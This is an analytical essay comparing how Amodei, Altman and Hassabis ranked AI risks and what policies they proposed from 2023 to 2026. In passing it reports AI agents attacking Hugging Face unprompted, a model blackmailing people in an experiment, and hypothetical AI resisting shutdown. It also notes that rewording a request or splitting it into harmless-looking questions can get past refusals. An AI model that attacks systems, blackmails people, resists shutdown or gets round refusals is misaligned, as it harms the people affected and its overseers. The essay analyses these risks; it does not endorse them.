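In October 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mainly about the good AI could do in fields such as medicine. He was less hopeful about peace and government. He thought AI would improve propaganda and surveillance, and he saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy unless people worked for that outcome.

His answer was an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI to keep autocracies from conquering or undermining them. Its members would secure their supply of chips, build larger systems quickly and keep chips from their adversaries. They would then use AI to become militarily superior, while offering a share of its benefits to countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining autocracies would become isolated, and Amodei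 hoped that they would eventually prefer to stop competing. He had given authoritarian power only a sentence or two in his Senate testimony, but now he proposed a strategy to counter it.

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked this strategy the same month in *The Hopium Wars*. His Future of Life Institute had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Tegmark thinks "the only winners will be machines" if the United States races China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

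Tegmark considers the entente strategy bad for American national security, whatever one thinks of the Chinese government, because the entente can benefit only from AI it can control. If nobody knows how to control AGI, the first country to build it loses along with everyone else, unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, who ends up stronger than the loser. Racing also leaves less time to learn how to control AGI.

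Amodei could answer that a lead also makes it possible to slow down. A coalition two years ahead of its rival can spend up to two years on safety without falling behind. With no lead, any delay would put it behind. On this view, keeping chips from China gives the coalition time to be cautious, which is the "breathing room" he had described to the Senate.

The answer has three weaknesses. A lead improves safety only if whoever holds it pauses to use the extra time, and in 2024 Amodei's plan was to build quickly, with no rule for when to slow down. The leading company's closest rival may well be another American company, in which case a national lead over China gives the leader no time to pause. And if learning to control AGI takes ten years, a two-year lead won't be enough.

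Amodei put authoritarian power first again in February 2025, after governments and companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit. In a statement on Anthropic's website, he called the summit a missed opportunity and named three subjects that needed more attention. The first was keeping democracies ahead in AI, so that authoritarian countries could not use it to dominate the world militarily. The second was security risks, from terrorists with biological weapons to AI systems that act on their own, and the third was economic disruption.

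Order of mention is weak evidence, and he didn't call this list a ranking. But it was his second statement in a row to put authoritarian power ahead of the danger he had stressed to the Senate, and in January 2026 he made the comparison explicit. He may have changed the order because he had come to expect much more powerful AI. An AI system that supplies a few missing steps is mainly useful to a terrorist, whereas a "country of geniuses" would be most useful to a state. This is a likelier reason than the arrival of a new administration in Washington, where talk of beating China was welcome, because he had proposed the entente before the November 2024 election.

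### Which dangers a test can find

By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes regulating the most capable AI models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. An independent body would test each model, and the government could block its release or have it withdrawn. Amodei had asked the Senate for something similar in 2023. Between those two proposals, Anthropic backed weaker laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, because he thought nobody yet knew which tests would matter.

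The power to block a model would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. It would not cover seizure of power, although Amodei had ranked that risk above destruction by small groups five months earlier.

Amodei deals separately with the abuse of AI by governments. Autonomous weapons would have to answer to courts, legislatures and senior officers, and a judge or legal panel might hold an off switch. The government could not use these weapons inside the United States, and ideally the police couldn't either. He would also close what he calls the data broker loophole, which lets agencies buy personal information that people have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI advice as good as the government's own. Against foreign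 autocracies, he proposes a coalition much like the entente, whose members would share chips, defend one another and renounce the use of AI for repression.

The obvious explanation for the separate treatment is that testing a model can't show whether someone will use it to seize power. A laboratory can check whether a model will help someone make a virus, but not who will own the model in two years or what orders they will give. A model that plans supply routes well is as useful for a coup as for a relief agency.

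This explains a good deal but not everything, because some properties of the model itself make a coup easier. Testers could check whether the model obeys plainly unlawful orders, or whether someone has secretly trained it to favour its maker. Amodei suggests training autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to legitimate authority, and somebody would have to test whether that training had worked.

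A stronger reason to leave seizure of power off the list is that the government would do the blocking. If officials could ban any model they thought might help someone seize power, they could ban the models their opponents use, even though their own side may be the one planning to seize power. Amodei probably has something like this in mind, because he wants to confine the blocking power to the four risks and asks for safeguards against "political favoritism". The omission is therefore consistent with his fearing seizure of power most.

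Two of the essay's five parts concern power, one at home and one abroad, which is also evidence against a change in his ranking. He warns of a "perfect storm for a surprise seizure of power" and writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He includes his own industry in this concern more plainly than he did in January, citing the East India Company as an example of a business that took on the powers of a state.

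Anthropic's commitments are less evenly spread. The company published two proposals with the essay, one on testing models and one on job losses, and Amodei promised substantial money to support them. He announced no comparable proposal on surveillance or autonomous weapons. For that danger, which he ranked higher in January, he offered only a list of "policy ideas we should consider". He says more proposals will come, and a bill on testing may have been easier to draft.

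### Slowing down, but not behind China

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control first among the risks of AI, followed by misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and then economic disruption. Seizure of power is not on that list, or on the similar list in Hindustan Times' summary of the message he published when Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

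Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. This had made AI advance much faster since about the summer, and he feared that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

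His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that others could verify what the companies were doing. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

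Authoritarian power limits how much the plan lets democracies slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that they can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei agrees with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He argues that the Chinese projects would take the alignment risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

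This largely answers the question he left open in January. While the lead lasts, loss of control takes priority and the companies should use the lead to work carefully. Once the lead is gone, they should keep pace with China unless it agrees to slow down too. He does not say that dictatorship would be worse than losing control of AI, and his argument doesn't depend on that claim. On his assumptions, if American companies stopped and China carried on, the world would face both dangers, because China might lose control of AI as well.

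Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that the same technology will obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, since Amodei mentions the alignment risks before the drones. But the objection applies to the second ground on its own. If control is as hard as Amodei fears, a Chinese government that rushed ahead would be unlikely to end up with an obedient drone army, and Tegmark's worry about the race would apply to that government too.

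Bauschard also points to a danger that Amodei's rule ignores. Amodei treats the American lead as time to work on safety, but if the lead is large, China might start a war during that time because it fears losing its chance to act. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the advantage became permanent.

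### What changed after "fundamentally untenable"

In January Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable" and offered only "a slight moderation". He now wants companies to limit how quickly their models improve. This is not quite a reversal, because he still rules out a halt and expects progress to seem fast, and even then he wanted democracies to use their lead to build AI more carefully. Mowshowitz complained in January that Amodei did not even propose building the capacity to slow down. Embedded evaluators would be part of that capacity, because companies are more likely to keep to a limit if someone can check that their competitors are keeping to it too.

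Amodei's reasons show that slowing down has become more urgent, but not that it has become easier. In January he had objected that competitors and autocracies would carry on regardless. Faster progress and a rogue swarm don't remove that obstacle unless they frighten other companies and governments as much as they frightened him. His plan could make a slowdown workable, with its outside checks and its limit on how much of the lead to give up, but he could have proposed most of it in January.

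He also explains why he did not support the 2023 call for a pause. He says the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reasonable distinction between 2023 and 2026, but it explains much less about the change since January, when he was already writing about a model that had blackmailed people in an experiment.

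It is also in tension with his 2023 Senate testimony that strict safety standards might lead to a "substantial slowdown" and that "this may be a necessary outcome". He can reconcile the two, because that slowdown would have resulted from models failing their tests, while a pause would have stopped work to gain time. But he clearly thought even then that some slowing might be justified.

### Whether the lead is long enough

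Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies only about six to seven months behind. If that is right, his own rule allows only about half a year of the one or two he asks for.

The same article gives Amodei a reason to think that a slowdown would shrink the American lead by less than the length of the delay. Chinese companies keep up partly by learning from American models and copying methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too.

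Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He thinks America's advantage over China lies more in having about nine times as much computing power for AI than in being a few months ahead in research. He expects that computing power to increasingly do the work of extra researchers as AI takes over more of the research. A country could slow down and still keep this advantage. Parrack also considers how the advantage might fail, for example if export controls stopped working or if China pooled its computers while American companies kept theirs separate.

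These arguments help Amodei, but they help least with his first worry, AI that builds better AI. According to ChinaTalk, the way of slowing down that best preserves the lead is to finish new models and wait longer to release them. Limiting computing power or automated research would give up a substantial part of the lead, though probably not all of it. But holding back finished models would do little to stop AI from building better AI, because this happens inside the companies before anything is released.

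### China's answer and the months that followed

The third step of the plan needs Beijing's cooperation. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "fearmongering" and that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Donald Trump also objected, describing calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

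A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), objects that nobody can expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". That seems too strong, since Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a missile treaty with it in 1987. But that treaty set both sides the same limit, and Amodei's unequal terms are a bigger difficulty than his language. He wants China to slow down while the United States goes on denying it advanced chips, so China would in effect be agreeing to stay second in a technology that he thinks will decide who dominates militarily.

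Amodei seems to know that an AI agreement with China would be hard to reach. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him telling CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China". In another interview, quoted in the hostile blog post *Silly* (2026), he hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He said a joint speed limit on AI would be "very difficult" because of the technology's military value. The blogger replies that nobody could detect violations of even the biological weapons ban. The interview suggests that Amodei would start diplomacy with biological weapons because agreement seems possible there, although his essay treated loss of control as the more pressing worry.

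Amodei went further on domestic policy in a sequel to the September essay, which *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discussed on 2 December. He proposed principles for American legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He had not proposed any speed limit in January. This time Mowshowitz complains that Amodei opens by asserting, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

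By the end of 2026, Amodei was asking his own industry to do more about loss of control than about any other danger. But he had not withdrawn his view that seizure of power is worse than destruction by small groups, and he was still unwilling to let China lead in AI.

| Date and text | First-named danger | Explicit comparison | Main policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023, Senate testimony | Present harms such as bias and misinformation | Medium-term risks, especially biological misuse, combine imminence and severity most alarmingly | Secure the AI supply chain and test models before release |
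| October 2024, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Authoritarian power, in the part on peace and government | None | A coalition of democracies with a lead in AI |
| February 2025, statement on the Paris summit | Authoritarian power | None | Keep democracies ahead and control the supply chain |
| January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* | Loss of control | Seizure of power is likely to be substantially more worrying than destruction by small groups | Sell no advanced chips to China |
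| June 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Cyberattacks | Severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks | Mandatory tests, with power to block a model |
| September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Loss of control | None, but the lead over China limits how far to slow down | Embedded evaluators and a coordinated slowdown |

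## Altman's rankings, 2023 to 2026

Altman gave his clearest ranking of the dangers at a banking conference in July 2025, when a member of the audience asked what kept him up at night. He said he worried more about a hostile actor getting superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first than about people losing control of it. His ranking is harder to tell from his essays and testimony, because he focuses on one danger in most of them, and not always the same one. Since 2024 he has mostly proposed the same remedy, more computing power and wider access to AI, whichever danger he was describing.

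### Persuasion and licences in 2023

In May 2023 Altman testified to the Senate subcommittee that would hear Amodei two months later. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him of his old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal asked Altman for his biggest nightmare and said his own was job losses. Altman replied with some optimism about jobs, according to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen "in a lot of different ways".

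That answer is compatible with any ranking of the dangers. Altman was more specific when Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use AI to predict public opinion and steer voters. He called this "one of my areas of greatest concern" and said he was also concerned about the general ability of models to manipulate people in individual conversations. Hawley had raised the subject and an election was due the next year, so this is weaker evidence than a ranking Altman had volunteered. But his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), has the same emphasis. It has separate headings for disinformation and cybersecurity, and mentions weapons only in a passage on how outside experts tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

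Amodei told the same senators to worry most about biology in the next few years. Altman's concern about persuasion was more about political power than mass death. Amodei would later list a similar danger, propaganda, among the tools of a dictator.

Altman wanted a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke their licences. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should require a licence, Altman suggested the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help "create novel biological agents". He also proposed testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The licences would therefore have covered manipulation, mass-casualty misuse and loss of control, without ranking them.

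War hardly came up. Senator Lindsey Graham gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change it, and Altman said the subject was far outside his expertise. Graham then asked about a drone that selects its own target, and Altman replied, "I think we shouldn't allow that." OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon some years later.

### Authoritarian governments and scarce computing power

By July 2024 Altman had turned his attention to authoritarian power. In a Washington Post article he called the control of AI the "urgent question of our time", as Ma (2024) reported in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* says the article describes a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. In an interview about the article, Altman said that the democratic world needed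 "to win here", according to Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024).

Altman's plan came three months before Amodei proposed his coalition of democracies, and the two have a lot in common. Both men wanted democracies to keep their lead and protect their models from theft. Amodei put more weight on denying chips to adversaries, while Altman put more on building infrastructure. Altman wanted the government to help pay for it, so that American companies would have the computing power "to expand access to AI", in a passage Lockwood quotes in *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*. GZERO Media also detected an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself, although Altman had asked for a licensing agency fourteen months earlier.

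The article shows that authoritarian power had become an important concern for Altman, but not that he ranked it above other dangers. He was comparing democratic control of AI with authoritarian control. A reader could agree that democracies should win and still be more afraid of an engineered pandemic.

Two months later, in his essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman argued that without enough infrastructure, AI would be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for rich people. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes the passage and his proposal to make computing power cheap and abundant.

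This is an unusual account of how AI could lead to war. Amodei worries about drone swarms and failing nuclear deterrents, whereas Altman treats AI as something countries would fight over, like oil. Abundance is a sensible remedy for that danger, because countries have less reason to fight over something they can all buy. But if AI decides who wins wars, a government will want more of it than its rival has, and doubling everyone's supply would leave that government as worried as before. Altman's own article in the Washington Post was about keeping a lead, which building more AI cannot give to both sides.

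Altman came closer to comparing dangers in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He expected that people would need more control over AI than they had been given over earlier technology, and that companies would have to open-source more models, publishing them so that anyone can run and alter them. He accepted that this would require trade-offs with safety, but still favoured "individual empowerment" because the other likely path he saw was authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations through mass surveillance. Fox Business' *AI will help lower prices, but could be used by authoritarian governments* quotes the argument at length.

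Altman did not say which risks he would accept more of, and he expected some unpopular restrictions for safety. Still, the passage suggests he would tolerate somewhat more misuse to make authoritarian power less likely.

However, a democracy could both stop AI models from helping with pathogens and forbid its own government to use AI for mass surveillance, which is roughly what Amodei recommends. Wide access is also a doubtful defence in the countries where surveillance is worst. The police there have chatbots too, and even someone with an excellent chatbot still sends messages over a network that the state controls.

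In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing on how to beat China in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he stressed that America's efforts should not be "slowed down" by ill-considered regulation. He had already told senators in 2023 that American leadership was critical, but by 2025 he thought the country could tolerate less regulation if it was to lead.

*The Gentle Singularity*, published a month later, is more hopeful and does not discuss bioweapons, war or authoritarian states. Altman's first proposed step is to "solve the alignment problem", so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want in the long run. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

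Loss of control comes first here because spreading superintelligence widely before anyone could steer it would multiply the trouble. As with the numbering in Amodei's January 2026 essay, the order does not show that Altman thinks it the worst danger. The second step is worded broadly enough to cover the United States and OpenAI. Unlike Amodei's list of actors who might seize power, it does not distinguish between a dictator and a successful start-up.

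### The three categories of July 2025

Six weeks after that essay, Altman spoke at a conference on capital rules for large banks. Rob Blackwell of IntraFi, a financial company, asked him what he worried about and how to prevent it. Altman described "three sort of scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025).

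In the first, "a bad guy gets superintelligence first" and uses it to do harm before anyone else has AI strong enough to stop him. His example was an adversary of the United States who designs a bioweapon, takes down the power grid and breaks into the financial system to take everyone's money. (The transcript has no comma between the bioweapon and the power grid, so they read as one attack, but he was surely listing separate ones.) He said AI models' biological and cybersecurity abilities were becoming "quite significant", and that OpenAI kept warning about this but the world was not taking it seriously.

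The second category was loss of control, which he illustrated with a machine that doesn't want to be turned off. He called this "less of a concern to me than the first category", but very grave if it happened. This suggests he ranked it lower because he thought it less likely, not less harmful.

In the third, AI models "accidentally take over the world" without malice. People come to depend on much smarter systems that they cannot understand. Altman explained this with chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a computer playing together were better than either alone. Altman said this lasted two or three months, until the human only made the computer's play worse. Such teams held their own for years before they became pointless.

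Altman saw a mild form of the same dependence in young people who told ChatGPT everything and did whatever it advised. He imagined a president who could do no better than follow the recommendations of "ChatGPT-7" without understanding them, and himself handing OpenAI over to it. Each of these decisions might be right, but together they would leave a machine making many of society's decisions. He found this category "quite scary" and harder to imagine than the other two, but did not rank it.

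Altman's first category combines dangers that Amodei separates. It includes both a "bad guy" and "an adversary of the U.S.", and both biological weapons and bank robbery. Amodei would put a terrorist with a pathogen under misuse for destruction and a hostile state under misuse for seizing power. The distinction matters because filters on a public chatbot may stop the terrorist but won't stop a government with its own AI.

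The word "first" also makes Altman's category narrower than it sounds. A terrorist group is very unlikely to build superintelligence before everyone else, so unless it steals the system, the bad guy must be a state or a company. Amodei's standard case is a person of ordinary skill who uses a model that anyone can rent. That person gets the model no earlier than the defenders do, so they fall outside Altman's category, even though their attack could also kill people. The category also excludes a government that uses superintelligence to rule its own people, and any abuse by the US government or OpenAI.

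Altman was answering an unexpected question in front of American bankers, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a worked-out theory. His ranking also can't be compared directly with Amodei's, because the categories differ. Altman ranked a hostile actor above loss of control, while Amodei ranked the seizure of power above destruction by small groups and, in the same essay, set loss of control aside.

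Altman's relative calm about loss of control fits his view of AI as a tool. Earlier in the conversation he put himself "very much in the tool camp" and said he didn't expect AI to have a morality of its own. In 2023 he had told the Senate to think of GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature. This view is a reason to doubt that AI will want to escape, but it is less reassuring about accidents, since tools can also do things their owners never intended.

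By October 2025 Altman seemed to be more worried about drift. The episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) lists among its topics why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than intentional takeover. If "takeover" means AI systems seizing control on purpose, he had put his third category above his second, though the comparison is in the programme's words. The concern resembles his 2023 warning to senators about people using AI to manipulate voters, except that he now feared AI might change people's minds without anyone intending it.

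### The case for spreading access

Altman has argued for two defences against a bad guy getting superintelligence first. The United States and its allies can get it first, or everyone can get it at about the same time. Both require a great deal of building.

Altman made his most ambitious call for building AI infrastructure in September 2025, in an essay called *Abundant Intelligence*. Altman (2025) wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and suggested that access to AI might one day be considered a human right. The essay does not mention tyrants or war. Altman's concern was that with too little computing power, people might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth. He added that increasing computing power was "the literal key to increasing revenue".

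Within about a year, Altman had therefore proposed much the same remedy for authoritarian power, wars over AI and a shortage of tutors. That makes his preferred policy poor evidence of which danger he fears most. The remedy could still be right, since a single policy can help with several problems, as Amodei's chip controls might.

As protection against concentrated power, the argument for wide access has three steps:

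1. Powerful AI gives its owner an advantage over everyone who lacks it.
2. If most people and countries have AI of similar strength, they can detect and resist anyone who tries to dominate them.
3. They will have it only if it is cheap and plentiful, because whoever controls a scarce resource decides who gets it.

The second step depends on everyone having AI of similar strength, which is hard to achieve under Altman's own account of AI economics. He writes in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Multiplying the resources by ten therefore adds a fixed amount of intelligence, and multiplying them by a thousand adds only three times that amount. Taken alone, this is good news for people with small budgets, as is his observation that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year.

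But he also claims that the value of each further step in intelligence grows "super-exponential[ly]". If so, a government three steps ahead of its citizens could have an enormous advantage over them, even if their cheap AI would have seemed astonishing a year earlier. Wide access protects people from that government only if they can use something close to the strongest model, at about the time the government gets it.

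The main objection is that a policy that gives the strongest models to every defender also gives them to every attacker, including those who want to cause mass casualties. Amodei argues that in biology one attacker is enough, while defenders respond too slowly. How much this matters depends on how much the models help attackers. The trial by Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave beginners no detectable advantage in a laboratory. If later models are similar, wide access adds little risk. But Altman was planning for superintelligence, and he told the bankers that it would make possible attacks that were otherwise hard to imagine.

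OpenAI's reply has two parts, the first of which is safeguards. In his 2023 written testimony, Altman said OpenAI offers its strongest models through its own services so it can watch for misuse and act on it. It trained GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests, and by its own figures the model refused to produce forbidden content more than 99% of the time. It also releases new models to gradually larger groups so it can fix problems while they are still small.

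The second part is resilience. Altman told the senators that building a very powerful AI in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well, because people and institutions need time to adjust. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he acknowledges that some things will go really wrong, but he trusts society to learn and adapt quickly.

Safeguards reduce the danger, but a 99% refusal rate is less reassuring when hundreds of millions of people use the product. A patient attacker can reword a refused request or divide a forbidden project into questions that look innocent. Resilience works well against fraud or bad advice, where people can learn from early mistakes, but much less well against a contagious pathogen, because the first mistake might kill millions.

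Altman's own examples at the Federal Reserve also suggest that society may adapt slowly. He was terrified that some banks still accepted a recording of a customer's voice as proof of identity, which AI had "fully defeated". He also complained that schools were still setting take-home essays two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. It seems optimistic to expect hospitals to be ready for a threat they haven't heard about when some banks have been slow to protect their own money from a known one.

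Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future* raises the opposite worry, that Altman would concentrate power instead of spreading it. It warns that a singularity built around a single company "contains within it the seeds of tyranny". On this view, people who rent superintelligence from OpenAI can use it but not control it, since the company sets the terms and can withdraw the service.

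Answering one of these two objections makes the other harder to answer. OpenAI can monitor users and block dangerous requests only because it keeps the model on its own computers, which also gives it power over those users. Publishing the model would prevent anyone from cutting users off, but it would also let a terrorist remove the safeguards. In his essays, Altman favours both more open-sourcing and "broad bounds" on what users may do, but he does not explain how those bounds would be enforced once a model is public.

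The conflict is smaller than it looks in biology, because hardly anyone needs help making a virus to resist a tyrant. A company could block that help and leave nearly everything else open. Cybersecurity is harder because finding a flaw in a bank's software takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it. In both fields, someone still has to decide what to block.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

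In 2026 Altman gave more attention to the economic side of concentrated power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, reported in March that Altman thought nobody knew what to do about the shift in balance from workers to owners. This develops his older worry that AI could become a tool for rich people, but it differs from the danger of a government or company that nobody can check.

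About eleven months after *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI published a statement of principles under Altman's name. TechRadar noted that it mentioned AGI only a few times in passing and instead discussed deploying AI more broadly. That fits his emphasis on access better than it fits any particular ranking of dangers.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being prompted to. The attack doesn't fit neatly into the ranking Altman had given a year earlier. He had listed cyberattacks among the things a bad guy might do with superintelligence, but this one needed neither a bad guy nor superintelligence. He had pictured loss of control as a machine that wakes up and refuses to be turned off, and the attack didn't require that either. If he had ranked loss of control second because it seemed less likely, he now had a strong reason to reconsider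 the order.

Altman had at least as much reason as Amodei to change his emphasis after the attack, since the agents belonged to his company, but this does not show that he changed his ranking. He could support stricter controls, or even a slower pace, whether he ranked loss of control above or below an adversary getting superintelligence first, because a company that cannot contain its own agents would also struggle to keep its technology from a hostile state. The clearest sign of a change would be a statement that he now feared loss of control more.

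The public argument that summer was largely about access. On 27 July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China. The next day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that making superintelligence widely available would guard against control by a few companies and governments. That same day, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it began to advance beyond human control. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as "trying to occupy both sides of the divide".

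That fairly describes what he had been writing since 2025, when he favoured access for nearly everyone and some limits that people would dislike. It could also describe a chief executive who wants to keep customers, regulators and his own staff on his side. It is weak evidence of how he ranks loss of control, because someone could want both wide access and strict tests whether he feared rogue agents or foreign governments more.

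| Date and text | First-named danger | Explicit comparison | Main policy request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Senate testimony | Significant harm to the world, of no particular kind | None, but manipulation is among his greatest concerns | An agency to license the most capable models |
| July 2024, Washington Post article | Authoritarian power | None reported | Keep democracies ahead through security and infrastructure |
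| September 2024, *The Intelligence Age* | War over scarce AI | None reported | Cheap and abundant computing power |
| February 2025, *Three Observations* | Authoritarian power, through mass surveillance | Individual empowerment justifies some trade-offs with safety | Wider access and more open-sourcing |
| May 2025, Senate testimony | Falling behind China, the subject of the hearing | None reported | No regulation that slows American AI |
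| June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* | Loss of control | None, but alignment must come before wide access | Solve alignment, then spread superintelligence widely |
| July 2025, Federal Reserve conference | A hostile actor who gets superintelligence first | Loss of control is less of a concern than the hostile actor | None, but he wants the world to take biological and cyber risks seriously |
| October 2025, *Conversations with Tyler* | Accidental persuasion, in the episode summary | Accidental persuasion is more worrying than intentional takeover | None reported |
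| March 2026, BlackRock summit | Loss of balance between labour and capital | None reported | None, since nobody knows what to do |

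## Hassabis's rankings, 2023 to 2026

Hassabis has changed his account of the dangers much less than Amodei or Altman have. When interviewers ask him what could go wrong, he usually gives the same two answers. Bad actors, including terrorists seeking mass casualties, could repurpose a general technology to do harm, and people could lose control of increasingly autonomous systems, which might then do things nobody intended. He seldom says which worries him more. He says even less about governments using AI to take or keep power, which worries Amodei more than destruction by small groups.

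### The same two dangers

Hassabis says he has thought about AI's risks since at least the start of DeepMind. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI is a "dual purpose technology", so bad actors could use the same capabilities that make it useful to do harm, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. The statement he signed in 2023 did not specify how AI might cause a catastrophe, so his later interviews are a better guide to what he fears.

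In February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Hassabis treated misuse and autonomy almost as one danger. He asked Axios, "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?" He then said that companies would build agentic systems, which plan and act by themselves, because they would be more useful, but that they would also be more powerful in the wrong hands. His concern about autonomy in that answer was who might direct these systems. Amodei called after the summit for democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, while Hassabis wanted rules that most countries would accept and warned that otherwise "you'll get nations competing".

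Four months later, at the SXSW festival in London, Hassabis told CNN that he had two separate worries, AI falling into the wrong hands and a lack of guardrails for autonomous models. Both worried him more than job losses, Eadicicco and Stewart (2025) report in *Google's DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*. Only a week earlier, Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The reporters also describe Hassabis as "most concerned" about misuse, which would put it above loss of control. But they quote no such comparison from him, and he called both risks "important, challenging ones".

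At an Axios summit in San Francisco in December 2025, he gave a concrete example, singling out cyberattacks on energy and water systems. According to the French article *Demis Hassabis parle de « Probabilité non nulle de désastre »*, he thought these were almost happening already, though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI. He also called the probability of an AI catastrophe "non-zero", which doesn't show how likely he thought it was. reporter.gr's *Μην ψάχνεις πια αλλού* adds that he wanted people to build defences quickly.

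Hassabis's term "bad actors" covers both a criminal gang that might attack a water system for ransom and a state that might attack one to weaken a country before invading. Amodei would treat these as different dangers, while Altman's "bad guy" is about as broad as Hassabis's term. People worried about terrorists and people worried about foreign armies could both agree with Hassabis.

He described the two dangers most clearly at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that he divided the risks into societal ones, when bad actors misuse AI, and technical ones, when systems behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* quotes him telling Bloomberg Television that as AI systems become more independent,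 they become more useful but also have more potential for "doing things that maybe we didn't intend". On this account, a company can't simply leave out the independence that makes systems dangerous, because customers are paying for it, so the company has to control both who uses the system and what the system does.

### What his company's researchers set aside

Researchers at Google DeepMind had organised their own work around nearly the same two dangers in April 2025. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, and describe four areas of risk:

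- Misuse, when a user deliberately tells an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, for example by attacking critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment, when the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes, when the system causes harm without realising it, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance.
- Structural risks, when harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so that changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

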